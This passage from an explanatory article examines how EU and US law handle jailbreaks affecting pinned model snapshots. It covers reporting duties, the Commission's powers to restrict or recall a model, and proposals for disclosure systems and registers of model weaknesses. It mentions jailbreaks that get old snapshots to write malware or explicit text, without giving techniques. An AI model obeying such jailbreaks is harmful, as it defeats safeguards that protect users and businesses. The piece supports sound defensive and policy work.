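The Act also lets a manufacturer fix only the latest substantially changed version of its software, if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without additional costs to adapt the hardware or software around it. By that standard, a provider could fairly tell the insurer to upgrade to the new snapshot only if the upgrade met those conditions. The insurer would have to reword its instructions and rerun 3,000 claims, and a newer model may cost more per request. The Act doesn't make clear whether retesting would count as an additional cost.

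Manufacturers normally have to support a product by handling its vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will have spent 14 months on Anthropic's API.

Professional users have some control over when they install fixes. The recitals accept that automatic updates could disrupt industrial or business systems, so the requirement to provide them doesn't apply there. The manufacturer must still tell those users about vulnerabilities and make fixes available, but it isn't responsible under the Act if they choose not to install them. If the manufacturer can't fix a very serious flaw, it may have to withdraw or recall the product, though the Commission's staff expect such cases to be exceptional.

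Most of these rules probably don't apply to a model served through an API, though they would otherwise be fairly sensible for the insurer and its provider. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that software that runs remotely often falls outside the Act. The Act generally covers software only if it is delivered to the user, for example as a download.

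The Act makes an exception for remote processing that a covered product needs in order to work, if the product's manufacturer developed the remote part or is responsible for it. The Act could therefore apply to the model behind a provider's own phone app. It probably wouldn't apply to the same model when the insurer's internal tool calls it over the API. A jailbreak that works through both could then trigger duties only because of the app.

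Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products within the Act have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to national incident-response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Jones Day (2026), they must report within 24 hours, and the duty includes products already on the market. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a jailbreak might qualify, but according to Orrick's summary, the guidance leaves the overlap with the EU's AI Act for possible later guidance.

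### When the state can take a model off the market

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information. Under Article 92, it can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

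The European Commission has the strongest power, under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act. It may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk across the EU. Providers that don't comply with these requests can be fined. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold talks with the provider before a request is made. The power applies from 2 August 2026.

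The Commission would be unlikely to choose the insurer's jailbreak as its first case. Systemic risk under the Act concerns the most capable models and effects large enough to matter across the EU market, and an eight-month-old snapshot may add little to what criminals can get elsewhere. The Commission would have a stronger case if the jailbreak also worked on the provider's newest model, or if millions of people were using the old one.

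If it did act, it might serve pinned customers better by restricting the model than by withdrawing it, because known businesses could still finish their tests. Any talks or evaluation beforehand would also give everyone more warning than the US order on Claude Fable 5 did, though a fast-moving attack might not leave time for either.

US states have concentrated on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

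California's definition of an incident includes catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model. A researcher's report that an old snapshot will write malware wouldn't normally meet that definition. Even when a provider has to report an incident, it reports to the state, so the insurer could go on using the snapshot without hearing about it.

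### Why the warning email rarely comes

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets a number in a public register, with a description and the affected versions. The insurer's security team can compare the register with a list of the software the insurer runs. The Commission's staff suggest this kind of check to manufacturers that use other companies' components in their products.

Language models have no settled equivalent. The insurer can look up its web server and its database, but not its pinned snapshot. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model when it announces the model's retirement, so it has a way to reach them. But the notices on its deprecation page don't list known jailbreaks.

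The AI Act may require more than that. Article 53 makes providers of general-purpose models keep information up to date for companies that build on those models, so that the companies understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A jailbreak that reliably defeats a snapshot's safeguards seems to be such a limitation. It is unsettled whether the duty extends to individual jailbreaks and how soon a provider would have to disclose one.

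Providers have a good reason to say little about a weakness in a pinned model, because a detailed warning would describe an attack that still works. A software maker, by contrast, can often publish a flaw and its fix on the same day. But a provider could leave out the prompt and still list the affected snapshots, the kind of harm, whether a filter now blocks the technique, and which version resists it. That would be enough for the insurer to disable the text box where claimants type, or to run its tests sooner.

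*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for collecting and passing on such reports. Researchers would use a standard form so that companies could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Providers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for people who test models in good faith. The third proposal, which matters most to the insurer, is shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect. This could include other developers whose models have the same weakness and businesses that have built on those models.

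Bug bounty programmes bring providers reports of weaknesses and pay for some of them, but they don't alert customers whose pinned snapshots are affected. The British researcher had told Anthropic how to get explicit writing from older Claude models, but a business that had pinned Claude Haiku 4.5 could still have learned of the problem from the news.

A register of model weaknesses would need more detail than one for ordinary software. An entry for a web server can simply name the affected version, but a jailbreak may work on a snapshot through one cloud company and fail through another that runs a different filter. It may also stop working and then return days later in a slightly different form. Each entry would therefore have to give the snapshot, the service used to reach it and the date of the last test, and somebody would have to keep repeating the tests.
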